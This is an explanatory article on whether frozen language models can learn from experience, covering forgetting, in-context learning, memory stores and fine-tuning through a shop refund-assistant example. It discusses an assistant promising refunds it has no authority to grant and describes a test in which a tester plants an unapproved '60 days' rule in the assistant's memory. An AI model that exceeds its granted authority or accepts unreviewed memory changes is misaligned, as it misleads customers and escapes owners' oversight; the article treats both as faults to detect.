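# Continual learning in frozen language models: can a deployed model learn lastingly from experience, and who checks what it learns?

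## What does it mean that a deployed model is frozen, and what would count as learning?

Continual learning is a system's ability to take in new knowledge and skills from a stream of experience without losing what it already had. People do this all the time, if imperfectly, but large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, do it only in part. A developer trains such a model on a very large body of text, tests it and releases it. After that, the model itself normally stays the same, however many conversations it has. Companies compensate by keeping written notes for the model, attaching small additions to it, or releasing a new version. Researchers disagree about which of these count as learning.

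Suppose a shop's customer-service assistant runs on a frozen model. The shop has cut its refund period from 30 days to 14. The assistant also tends to promise refunds it has no power to grant when a customer is upset enough, and the staff then have to go back on the promise. The owners want it to use the new refund period and stop making such promises. They want both changes to last and everything else about the assistant to stay the same.

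### Weights, context and memory

A language model is a network of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next, and large models have many billions of them. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, the weights start out random and training adjusts them little by little. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and a program compares the prediction with the actual next piece and shifts the weights slightly to make that piece more likely. Later rounds adjust the weights again so that the model behaves acceptably, but the finished model contains no list of facts that anyone could open and correct.

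When someone uses the model, its weights determine how it computes output text from the input text. The weights don't change, even if the user tells the model that it did a good job.

The context varies. This is the text the model receives when it answers, such as the shop's instructions, the conversation so far, and perhaps a policy document. A context can be very long (Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, could take in the equivalent of about 25 novels), but it ordinarily lasts only for the session. Assistants that seem to remember a customer from last week rely on the harness, the program around the model that builds its context and runs its tools. The harness saves text in a database, called an external memory, and later puts it back into the context. Without an external memory, an agent that solves a difficult request today "starts from zero" when the same request comes back tomorrow,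 as *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) puts it.

### Why developers freeze a release

Businesses that build on a model want it to behave next month as it does now. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that each model name refers to one fixed set of weights and that an updated version ships under a new name. OpenAI said in 2023 that customers can stay with the version they know because a new version may do worse at some tasks even if it is better on most measures. The statement is quoted in *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

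The promise covers only the weights. Anthropic warns that changes to the surrounding infrastructure, such as safety filters, can produce small differences in behaviour, and that changes to the harness can produce larger ones. On 16 April 2026 the company added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming assistant, to make its answers less wordy. Combined with other changes to the instructions, this made the assistant's code worse, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) noted that the weights had stayed the same throughout.

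Another reason to freeze a model is to keep its test results relevant. Before release, a developer measures how accurate the model is and how it handles dangerous requests. If the weights then changed with every conversation, those results would soon be out of date (how well they hold for a frozen model with a growing memory is a separate problem). Users could also damage the model. Transformer points out that if user feedback went straight into the weights, malicious users could easily teach a model to be racist, and even well-meaning ones would probably make it forget its original training.

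The worry that new training will erase what a network has already learned has a long history. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a small neural network on the 17 sums that add 1 to a number from 1 to 9, in either order. Once it got them all right, they trained it on the corresponding sums with 2. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that within five rounds of the new training, accuracy on the original sums fell from 100% to 20%. By the tenth round it was 1%, and by the fifteenth it was zero. French contrasts this with a 1959 experiment in which people who learned a second list of word pairs forgot the first only gradually.

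This happens because all the sums share one set of weights. Training on the ones moves the weights to a setting that gets the ones right. Training on the twos then pushes them towards any setting that gets the twos right, and nothing in the procedure keeps them near the old one. Sharing weights also lets a network generalise, so it is hard to remove the defect without losing some of that ability. French describes the defect as an extreme case of the stability–plasticity problem, which is how to build a system that responds to new input without being severely disrupted by it.

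A network that learned 34 sums shows the mechanism, but not how bad the damage would be in a modern language model. French reports that networks that seem to have forgotten everything can often relearn it quickly, and that the interference disappeared in networks first trained on a broad sample of a regular domain. Language models have had very broad training of this sort. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* therefore describes them as more robust in some respects, but adds that a small round of further training can damage abilities the user never thought to test.

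### What can change when the weights do not

The situation fits into one expression:

p_θ(y | x, m)

This is the probability that a model with weights θ gives the answer y when it receives the input x and the stored text m. For the shop, x is the customer's message and m is whatever text the harness adds, such as standing instructions, policy pages and notes from earlier conversations. Freezing the model keeps θ at its release value, θ₀. If the same customer message gets a different spread of answers in June than it got in January, m has changed. The harness can also act on an answer after the model produces it, for instance by blocking it, but that doesn't change the probability. *Memento-Skills*, a paper on an agent that rewrites its own written skills, states that with θ fixed, "all adaptation must come from the input". *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) treats adapting a frozen model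 as an optimisation problem, a search for better input text.

A memory usually holds more than the model sees at once, so something has to choose. *Memento-Skills* (2026) writes the behaviour of the whole system as a sum over the items c in a memory M. In the notation above:

P(y | x, M) = Σ μ(c | x, M) · p_θ(y | x, c)

Here μ is the probability that the retrieval step picks item c. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shop's memory holds both the old policy page and the new one. Retrieval returns the new page 80% of the time, and the model then outputs "14 days" in 98% of cases. The other 20% of the time, retrieval returns the old page, and the model outputs "14 days" in only 2% of cases. The customer therefore gets the right answer with probability 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 79%. If someone deletes the old page, so that retrieval always returns the new one, the figure rises to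 98% even though the model has not changed.

The expression also shows that stored text can only select among behaviours that θ₀ made possible at release. That range is wide enough for a frozen model to follow a refund rule that somebody wrote this morning, but there may be tasks that it can't do reliably however good the notes are. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, treat this limit as something to measure, by giving the frozen model worked examples and testing how often it succeeds on combinations that the examples leave out. They don't claim that training would do better where the model already succeeds often enough.

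### Three arrangements and one word

People speak of a model "learning" in three different situations. If the shop writes a note saying that the refund period is now 14 days, m changes and θ₀ stays the same. If the shop trains an adapter, θ₀ still stays the same, but the model now runs with a small set of added weights φ, as p_θ,φ(y | x, m), and the shop can remove φ later. Transformer compares the usual kind of adapter, called LoRA, to a sticky note in a cookbook. If the developer trains a new version, a different set of weights, θ₁, replaces θ₀. The shop then has a different model, which may treat refunds differently for reasons unrelated to the shop. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* calls frequent replacement of this kind "release cadence, not continual learning".

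Researchers are already testing ways to change a model's weights after its initial training. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, describes test-time training, which updates part of a model's weights while the model is in use. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* covers a Google research method with a scheduled "sleep" phase, during which a model moves what it picked up in use into long-term weights. In November 2026 a team from six US universities reported that a freely downloadable model with 27 billion weights had edited some of its own weights. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The evidence is thin so far. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication, and three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves.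 Each session also started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. Still, results like these support seeing freezing as a decision about how to release a model.

### The dispute over "learning"

Transformer defines learning narrowly, as updating a model's weights. Xu and colleagues defend a more careful version of this view. They observe that if an agent only ever writes to an external store, its weights never change (θ_t = θ₀ at every later time t), so its thousandth session begins from the same weights as its first. They compare the agent to a person who keeps a diary. The diary helps only if its owner opens it, and only if the new situation is enough like the old one to prompt a look. Someone who has absorbed the lesson doesn't depend on either condition. Their test is therefore to let the agent gather experience, withhold the note, and see what it has retained.

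They recommend an external store of notes for facts that change quickly, belong to one user, or may need deleting. They also count adapters, and retrieval rules that improve through experience, as real changes of state, so they don't limit learning to changes in the original weights.

*Continuous learning requires durability, not weight updates*, a note on a personal website, takes the opposite view. It uses a definition it credits to Herbert Simon, that learning is any more or less permanent change in a system's capacity for adapting to its environment. Under this definition, an improvement must outlast the session, but it doesn't have to change the weights. A rule that a system writes down after a failure and uses in later runs counts as learning, as does an automatic check that catches a recurring mistake.

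An experiment by Tablan and colleagues at a firm called The Memory Company can be interpreted under either view. They gave each of two frozen models, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, a store that turned feedback from each task into written rules. At first the models did no better than without the store, but as it filled, their success rates rose while the baselines stayed flat. Each model also beat its own baseline when it used the store the other had built. On Simon's definition, both systems learned. Xu and colleagues could reply that neither model did, and the transfer gives them some support, because what one model gained could pass to the other as text, without transferring any weights.

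Both sides would predict these results, which suggests that much of their disagreement is about whether "learning" should describe the model alone or the model together with its memory. The withholding test cannot settle that, because a lesson stored in an adapter would also disappear when the adapter was removed. The test does show where a lesson is stored, which has practical consequences. A note works only when the harness puts it in front of the model, so something must recognise when the note is relevant. Changed weights act on every input, including inputs where nobody wanted the change. Whether some abilities can come only from changed weights is an empirical question, and Xu and colleagues concede that they have no compute-matched experiment on a leading model to answer it.

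The broader usage is more convenient for the shop, as long as we say which part changed. Under that usage, any change to the weights, memory, instructions or harness is an update if it persists and alters later behaviour.

### Four tests for a lesson about refunds

The owners are asking for more than one kind of lesson. That the refund period is 14 days is a fact, and the assistant can state it or get it wrong. Working out whether a parcel that arrived on 28 February and came back on 13 March is still in time is a skill, and only fresh cases show whether the assistant has it. Not promising refunds it cannot grant is a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, without a reminder. An assistant may recite the rule about promises perfectly and break it two messages later when the customer starts to plead. To test a disposition, then, one has to set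 up the situation, leave the rule unmentioned and watch. (Whether a standing note in the context counts as a reminder depends, once again, on whether one is judging the model or the whole system.)

An update is *durable* if it still works in later sessions and after later updates. The shop can check this by opening new sessions over several weeks, asking about refunds in different words, and asking again after changing something unrelated, such as the delivery charges. To check the promises, it would replay the difficult conversations with new customers and new complaints.

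It is *selective* if it changes the intended behaviour and leaves the rest alone. Suppose the shop also offers a 30-day price guarantee. The update is not selective if the assistant now gives 14 days for that guarantee too, or if it stops promising any refunds, even those it may grant. Selectivity can be checked by asking a fixed set of questions on other subjects before and after the update and comparing the answers.

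An update is *revisable* if the shop can later correct or withdraw it without redoing everything else. If the owners settle on 21 days in the spring, they should be able to change only that, and the assistant should still handle promises as they taught it to. The shop can check this by reversing the update on a copy of the system, then running the tests for this lesson and for every lesson since.

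Conversations alone cannot show whether an update is *reviewed*, meaning that someone accountable tested and approved it before it took effect. The shop needs a record of who approved the update, the test results and an approval date earlier than the date the update went live. It should also test whether an update can bypass review. A tester can pose as a customer, tell the assistant that the refund period is now 60 days and ask it to remember this. If the assistant tells the next customer "60 days", the update is durable even though nobody at the shop approved it.

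## How much can a frozen model learn from text kept outside its weights?

The quickest way to teach the shop's assistant the new refund period is to put a sentence about it in the context. The model then outputs "14 days". This is in-context learning, the ability of a model to pick up a fact, a rule or a pattern from the text it receives and apply it at once, with its weights unchanged. Every store of notes relies on this ability, which researchers first noted in GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. A model can also learn from examples in the context. If it receives five customer messages, each with a label such as "refund" or "exchange", it will usually label a sixth in the same way, even if no instruction explains the labels.

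### How context acts like a change of weights

Most of today's language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of blocks. They split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token as a list of numbers. In each block, an attention layer first mixes information from other tokens into the current token's list. A small network then processes the result, starting by multiplying it by a table of weights, W. This network works on each token separately, so the refund notice can affect how the model processes the customer's question only through attention.

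Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, asked what change to W would have the same effect as a given context. Write A(x) for the list that attention produces for a token x with no context, and A(C, x) for the list it produces when the context C comes first. They looked for a change ΔW that makes the block give the same result without the context as it originally gave with it:

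(W + ΔW) · A(x) = W · A(C, x)

Many changes would do this. The smallest one is

ΔW = W · [A(C, x) − A(x)] · A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

The term in square brackets is the difference the context makes to attention's output. Suppose the lists are single numbers, W is 3, and attention gives 2 without the refund notice and 4 with it. With the notice, the first step of the network gives 3 × 4 = 12. To get 12 without the notice, the weight would have to be 6, so ΔW is 6 − 3 = 3. The formula gives the same result, 3 × (4 − 2) × 2 / 2² = 3.

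The computer never carries out this change, so W is still 3 when the next customer writes, and without the notice the effect is gone. ΔW also depends on x, so in general no single weight change exactly reproduces the effect of a context for every question. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to any token in a sequence and to blocks closer to those in real models.

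Dherin and colleagues checked the equivalence on a ten-layer transformer trained to fit linear rules to examples, and the two computations agreed to about a millionth. They also trained a transformer's weights on the same examples that they had put in its context, and the errors shrank in a similar way. The second result is better evidence of something like learning, which the equivalence alone cannot show because it holds for any text and even for an untrained network. Both experiments used small networks on a mathematical exercise, so they provide little evidence of how well a large model will follow a shop's policy.

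### When lessons share a context

A real context usually holds more than one lesson. Li, Ding and Hu (2026), in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, worked out what happens in a simplified transformer that meets several tasks in a row, with the same number of examples for each. Every task has its own rule, a set of coefficients w, which the model has to infer. When there are plenty of examples, the main error on task number t is

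‖ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_t) / t − w_t ‖²

The simplified model applies the average of all the rules so far. If the first task is "multiply by 1" and the second is "multiply by 3", it multiplies by 2 in the second task. More examples of both tasks reduce the random error, but the model still multiplies by 2 instead of 3. If the two rules are nearly the same, the average is nearly right and the earlier examples help.

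The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, even though real attention can favour the relevant examples. The prompt contained examples of judging whether a text is positive or negative, followed by examples of sorting news by topic. With one example of each, the model's accuracy on topics was 58.0%, compared with 73.6% without the sentiment example. When the prompt then returned to sentiment, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 47.2%, about what guessing between two options would achieve. With 19 examples of each, the sentiment examples no longer reduced accuracy on topics, but accuracy on sentiment was still only 53.6%.

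All the examples were still in the context, so the drop came from how the model used them. Current assistants run on much larger models, for which the drop may be smaller. Still, the result gives the shop a reason not to paste its whole handbook into every conversation.

### Finding the right text

Retrieval is the usual way to choose which text to put in the context. A program first splits the shop's documents into passages, perhaps a paragraph each. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and the program stores these lists in an index. When a customer writes "Can I still send this back?", the program converts the message in the same way, searches the index for the closest passages and inserts the best few into the context before the model answers. The search can find the refund page even though the message doesn't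 contain the word "refund".

Each step can go wrong. The split may put "14 days" in one passage and the exception for faulty goods in the next. The search may rank the delivery page above the refund page. According to the abstract of *Panini*, a system for structured memory, irrelevant passages also lead to more unsupported answers, and the model wastes computation by reprocessing the same documents for every question.

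Panini does more processing when it stores a document. It turns the text into question–answer pairs and links them through the people, things and events they mention. The refund page might become "How long does a customer have to return an item?" with the answer "14 days", and "When does the period begin?" with the answer "on delivery". To answer a question, the system follows the links and gives the model only the chain of pairs it needs. Across six question-answering benchmarks, it scored 5% to 7% higher on average than competing methods and used 2 to 30 times fewer tokens of context. It also gave fewer unsupported answers when the documents did not contain the information needed. These tests are about what documents contain, so they are more relevant to the refund period than to the promises.

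### From an episode to a lesson

No document describes how the assistant gives in to upset customers, so that lesson has to come from the conversations themselves. An agent's memory is meant for such lessons (an agent is a model that works through many steps and uses tools). The harness records an episode, such as a conversation in which the assistant promised a refund that staff had to withdraw. A model reads the record and extracts a lesson. The harness stores the lesson, retrieves it when a similar conversation begins, and occasionally merges it with related lessons or discards it.

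The agent can do some of this filing itself. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a test of agents whose contexts keep growing, includes memory tools that let a model create, read, update and delete files that persist between conversations. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on a discussion forum, recommends keeping short notes in the context at all times and detailed documentation on disk for the model to open when needed.

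Reflexion, an early method from 2023, has the model write down what went wrong after a failed attempt, and the harness includes that explanation in the next attempt. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to a stream of different tasks. Each item in its store has a title, a one-sentence description and a few lines of advice. For each new task, the harness searches for similar past tasks and adds their lessons to the agent's instructions. Afterwards a model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing a correct answer. New items record strategies to repeat from successes and warnings from failures. The shop's item might be titled "Check authority before offering a refund" and contain advice to pass the case to staff if a customer presses for a refund outside the period.

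The ReasoningBank paper tested its memory store on WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites such as an online shop and a discussion forum. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 40.5% of the tasks without a memory and 48.8% with ReasoningBank. Storing raw records of past attempts gave 42.1%, and storing routines from successful attempts gave 44.1%. With ReasoningBank, two other frozen models improved by 7.2 and 4.6 percentage points. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% when lessons from failures were added. The shop's lesson about promises also came from a failure.

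The notes helped on Mind2Web, another web benchmark, but nearly every task still failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate on new tasks rose from 3.5% to 5.1%, counting only tasks in which every step was correct. The model that judged the attempts was right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks. This did little harm, as success rates were similar when the researchers simulated judges that were right between 70% and 90% of the time. But the simulated mistakes were random, and a judge in the shop might make the same mistake repeatedly. A customer who has just been promised a refund usually leaves happy, so a judge that reads only the conversation could record the promise as a success every time. To prevent this, the harness would have to also show the judge what the staff did the next day.

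### Rewriting the standing instructions

Other methods put the lessons into the standing instructions, which the model receives in every conversation, so it doesn't have to search for them. GEPA, from 2025, looks for better instructions by trial and error. It runs the current version on some tasks and records the model's reasoning and tool use. A model then reads these records, explains what went wrong, and proposes a revision. GEPA treats this as an evolutionary search in which each revision is a "mutation". It keeps several strong versions and builds later revisions on them. If one version is best with upset customers and another is best at working out dates, GEPA can keep both for a while, which makes the search less likely to get stuck.

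Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Agentic Context Engineering* that in some settings GEPA has beaten reinforcement learning, which trains weights with rewards. But they object that methods like GEPA favour brevity. They cite earlier work on writing software tests, in which repeated optimisation kept producing nearly the same bland instruction: "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected".

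They also describe a more sudden failure, context collapse, which occurs when a model rewrites its whole memory at every step. In one run of an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no memory.

Their own method, ACE, keeps a playbook of separate entries. Each entry has an identifier, a short piece of advice, and counters for how often it helped or harmed. One model plays three roles. As the Generator, it attempts a task and marks the entries that were useful or misleading. As the Reflector, it studies the attempt and extracts lessons, and as the Curator it turns these into small edits. Ordinary program code then applies the edits. It adds new entries at the end, updates existing ones in place, and drops entries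 that are close to being duplicates. *DeepEdu-F* (2026), a paper on language models for education in Vietnam, writes the process as follows, with θ for the weights:

P_{t+1} = Apply(P_t, Δ_t),  θ_{t+1} = θ_t

P is the playbook, and Δ is the set of edits after interaction t. Entries that the edits don't mention carry over word for word, so a single careless rewrite cannot wipe out the whole memory. The equation doesn't specify where good edits come from, or which entries the model should receive once there are too many. According to *DeepEdu-F*, these two choices determine whether the agent improves.

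ACE raised the average score of a frozen DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4% to 59.4% on AppWorld, where an agent has to write code to operate simulated applications such as email. GEPA reached 46.4%. A version of ACE with no Reflector and only one pass through the training tasks still reached 55.1%, so most of the gain came from simply keeping an itemised playbook. The longer context adds to the cost, but in a test with OpenAI's service, 91.8% of the input tokens came from a cache, which cut the charge for input by 82.6%.

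The method depends on good feedback. In AppWorld, the code either runs or fails, and ACE averaged 57.2% even when the Reflector was given no correct answers. On FiNER, a test of labelling items in financial documents, an agent that built its playbook while it worked improved from 70.7% to 76.7% when given the correct answers but fell to 67.3% without them. A playbook can preserve bad lessons as well as good ones. The shop is more like FiNER, because no error message appears when the assistant promises too much.

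### Scores over a sequence of tasks

These tests mostly measure whether a memory helps with new tasks. In *Harness Continual Learning*, Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026) also measured performance on earlier tasks. They kept a model frozen and let the harness change, including its prompts, stored experience, list of skills and the rules for choosing among them. One test used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a simulated home. The agent practised six kinds of task in turn, with ten episodes of each, and then faced 134 test episodes. They defined forgetting as the average drop, across the earlier kinds of task, from the best score to the final score.

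The method, HCL, has two versions. The strict version rejects any update that breaks even one of a sample of earlier successes, and the loose version has no such limit. The table compares both with a fixed harness, plain retrieval and two other memory methods, MemP and MemRL. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Average success | Cooling tasks | Two-object tasks | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
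| Fixed harness | 47.1 | 9.5 | 58.8 | – |
| Plain retrieval | 55.6 | 14.3 | 58.8 | 1.7 |
| MemP | 53.2 | 9.5 | 47.1 | 5.2 |
| MemRL | 60.7 | 57.1 | 41.2 | 1.8 |
| HCL, strict | 61.7 | 28.6 | 76.5 | 2.6 |
| HCL, loose | 63.0 | 19.0 | 100.0 | 10.9 |

The same frozen model gained almost 16 points from changes to the text and rules around it. It also forgot, although its weights never changed. An edit that helps with a new task can change which notes the model receives on an old one and cause it to fail the old task. The lead over other methods is less certain. Kang and colleagues compare the loose version with a best rival at 55.56% in their text, but their table lists MemRL at 60.68%. The lead over MemRL is 2.3 points, or roughly three episodes out of 134. The methods differ much more on particular tasks than on average, and MemP and MemRL both did worse on two-object tasks than a harness with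 no memory.

In the first of two further sequences, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash worked through two sets of questions that require combining several facts, one set of logic problems and one of school arithmetic problems. With the loose version, its average rose from 63.7% to 76.1%, and forgetting stayed below half a point. More than half of that gain came from arithmetic, which rose from 65.2% to 96.0%. A 2026 model that fails a third of school arithmetic problems is probably losing marks for something other than arithmetic, such as the form of its answers. Notes can correct that quickly, but in that case they bring out an ability the weights already contained.

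The second sequence used images. Every memory method raised the frozen model's average score from 46.8 to at least 64.8, but lowered its score on general questions about pictures from 85.5 to between 77.6 and 79.8. The measure of forgetting doesn't include this loss, because it compares a method only with its own earlier scores and the picture questions came last. The shop should therefore also compare its assistant with a copy that has no memory.

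How much a frozen model gains depends partly on which model writes the notes. Qwen3-4B, a small model, averaged 35.1% when it wrote its own updates and 45.8% when a larger model wrote them, with Qwen3-4B still doing all the answering. *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives a possible explanation, which is that the writer has to work out what a fresh copy of the model doesn't already know and how that copy will respond to the note. The essay predicts that models will get better at this as they improve, but reports no experiment. Zhang and colleagues found that ACE still helped when a much weaker model served as the Reflector. They began with a far larger model than Qwen3-4B, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

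### How a stored lesson fails

Suppose the shop has a good note about promises, the harness retrieves it in 80% of the conversations where it applies, and the model follows it in 90% of those. The model then follows the note in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the conversations where it applies.

Out of 1,000 such conversations, the assistant follows the note in 720. In another 80, the note is in the context but the assistant makes the improper promise anyway. In the remaining 200, the note never reaches the context, so the assistant behaves as it did on release. If it makes an improper promise in half of those, the total is 180, compared with 500 without the memory. That is a large improvement, but the owners asked for an assistant that doesn't make improper promises, and this one still makes them in nearly one difficult conversation in five.

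Perfect retrieval would raise the 72% to 90%, but if the assistant always followed the note when it was retrieved, the rate would rise only to 80%. On these figures, the shop should improve retrieval first. It can measure the two rates separately by placing the note in a set of test conversations by hand and counting how often the assistant follows it.

Retrieval can miss a relevant lesson because the search compares topics, while the lesson about promises applies to a kind of situation. If a customer writes that her daughter's birthday is ruined but doesn't mention refunds, the closest match may be the passage on late deliveries. A standing instruction would avoid this problem, but it takes up space and adds another lesson that can interfere with the others.

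The space for notes eventually runs out. *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives an example, with invented figures, of an agent that has room for 500,000 tokens of notes. The agent does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens about each, so it fills the space in 50 days. The author thinks that most notes could be much shorter. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic. In *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, they argue that a store of separate notes either grows without limit or has to be compressed so heavily that it may lose something critical.

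**Stale and contradictory notes.** ReasoningBank adds new items and keeps the old ones. If the shop did the same, the 30-day note would remain beside the 14-day one. Both would match the customer's question almost equally well, because the search ranks notes by similarity of meaning, not by whether they are current. Removing near-duplicates isn't a reliable fix, because the two notes may differ only in a number, and the program might keep both or drop the new one as a duplicate. The shop needs to date its notes and record which one replaces which. Identifiers like those in ACE make a single entry easy to find and change, though deleting a note doesn't necessarily remove everything the system derived from it. Some contradictions are harder to find, such as an old email template that says "within a month".

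**Conflict with the weights.** Sometimes a model has the right note in its context and still gives the wrong answer. In the equation from Dherin and colleagues, the context adds ΔW to W, so W still affects the answer. A model that often saw 30-day refund periods in training may lean towards "30 days", and training it to be helpful may make it more likely to give a comforting promise. The note has to outweigh these tendencies in every conversation. One way to test this is to change the number in the note to 21, 14 and 9 days in turn. If the assistant makes more mistakes as the period becomes more unusual, the weights are probably overriding the note.

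A note can also influence a model's answers too much. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that when an irrelevant note was placed in the context, Claude ignored it, while Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, always mentioned it. That is one user's experience. The lower scores on picture questions in the study by Kang and colleagues are firmer evidence that a memory can make a model get questions wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly, although the scores alone don't explain why. At the shop, an assistant making this kind of error might apply 14 days to the 30-day price guarantee.

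**Lost conditions.** A lesson is often true only under a condition, and summaries tend to drop conditions. Suppose a note is "The refund period is 14 days for orders placed from 1 March; earlier orders keep 30 days". A model that tidies the memory might shorten it to "The refund period is 14 days". The assistant would then reject valid claims on February orders. Similarly, "Do not promise a refund outside the period unless a manager has approved it" could become "Do not promise refunds", and the assistant would stop granting refunds that the shop owes.

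Such a loss is harder to notice than the collapse from 18,282 tokens to 122, because the memory is hardly any shorter and most customers still get the right answer. Every later summary also starts from the faulty one. Kang and colleagues keep a limited number of raw episodes alongside the summaries, so there is at least something to check a summary against. The shop could also store the condition in a separate field that the tidying step may not edit and, after every change to the memory, test the assistant with one order from 28 February and one from 1 March.

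## What happens when the weights are trained on new experience?

A stored note doesn't help if the harness fails to retrieve it. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, avoids this problem by putting the lesson into the weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the shop would write customer questions, pair each one with a good answer, and train the model until it gives such answers without a note. The same training may also change answers the shop wanted to keep.

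### What one training step does

Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the model's output is far from the desired one. For one question x with the answer tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss in supervised fine-tuning is

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1})

It falls as the model gives the right tokens more probability. The gradient, ∇L, lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. A gradient step moves every weight a little in the opposite direction, with a small number η setting the size of the step:

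θ_new = θ − η ∇L_new(θ)

This formula contains only the loss on the new example. The loss on an old example changes too, by approximately

−η ∇L_old · ∇L_new

The dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results. The step helps with both examples if the sum is positive and makes the old answer worse if it is negative.

A toy assistant has only three weights, s, r and g. It answers refund questions with s + r days and questions about the price guarantee with s + g days. At release, s is 30 and the others are 0, so both answers are 30. Training on "14 days" for refunds lowers s and r equally, because both contribute equally to the error, and ends at s = 22 and r = −8. The refund answer is now 14, but the guarantee answer has fallen to 22, although no training example mentioned the guarantee. Setting r to −16 and leaving s alone would have corrected the refund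 answer without changing the guarantee answer, but both solutions fit the refund examples equally well.

### Protecting old behaviour

Replay mixes earlier material into the new training. If the three-weight assistant is also trained to answer "30 days" for the guarantee, training ends at a setting that gets both answers right. Replay protects only what the replayed material covers or resembles. The shop doesn't have the developer's training text, but it could ask the released model a broad range of questions and replay its answers. It would have to remove any answers that mention the old refund period, or replay would teach the 30-day refund rule again.

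Joint training is the extreme case of replay, in which every round includes all the material. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, trained a small model on long documents, either all at once or piece by piece. With documents of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model answered 41.5% of questions correctly after joint training and 23.0% after piecemeal training. Without either kind of training it scored 29.5%, so piecemeal training made it worse.

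Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs no old examples during the new training. It adds a penalty for moving weights that matter to old behaviour:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ* is the old set of weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_i estimates the importance of weight i from the squares of its gradients on old examples. In the three-weight assistant, the guarantee depends on s and g, so the penalty holds those two in place and only r changes. A real model has billions of weights that act in combination, but the penalty treats each one separately. Wang and colleagues also say that estimating F reliably takes a lot of computation for large models.

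A low-rank adapter (LoRA) restricts the form of the change. For a table of weights W, it learns two thin tables, B and A, whose product is the update:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter, in which B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, holds 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. After training, the shop can keep the adapter separate or merge it by adding BA to W. In 2024, Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA caused less forgetting than training all the weights when they taught models to write code. But even a small adapter can change a weight that affects many answers.

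### Forgetting and how far the outputs move

These remedies would be easier to compare if something measurable during training predicted the damage. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for such a measure. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which compares two sets of probabilities for the same possible outputs:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

The measure is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as they differ more. P came from the original model and Q from the fine-tuned one, both measured only on questions from the new task. The shop could therefore make this measurement without knowing anything about the old training data.

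The researchers first fine-tuned versions of a small language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, some by supervised training on answers and others by rewarding correct results. At the same level of success on the new task, the reward-trained versions kept more of their old abilities. To find out why, the researchers used a tiny network trained to recognise clothes and to sort images of digits into even and odd. They trained it further on the digits and measured how well it still recognised the clothes. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the weight changes explained at most 58%, even when each change was scaled by the importance of that weight, as in elastic weight consolidation.

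In this task, any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so the researchers could choose the fully correct labelling closest to what the network already produced. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than training with rewards. The amount of forgetting from supervised training therefore depends heavily on which correct answers it uses. Training with rewards usually causes less forgetting because it works from answers the model already tends to give.

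In the language models, the same kind of curve explained 71% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noisy measurements. They don't know the mechanism by which larger shifts do more damage, and they haven't tested the relationship on the largest models. For the shop, the result suggests training the assistant on its own answers, with "30 days" changed to "14 days" and little else edited, instead of on terse paragraphs from a policy manual.

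### Self-distillation

A model can produce such answers itself if it has the lesson in its context. Self-distillation trains a model to match the outputs it gives when it has better information, or the outputs of an earlier version of itself. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), the same model acts as student and teacher. The student receives only the question and writes an answer. The teacher receives the question and a worked example, and computes the probability of each possible next token at every point in the student's answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

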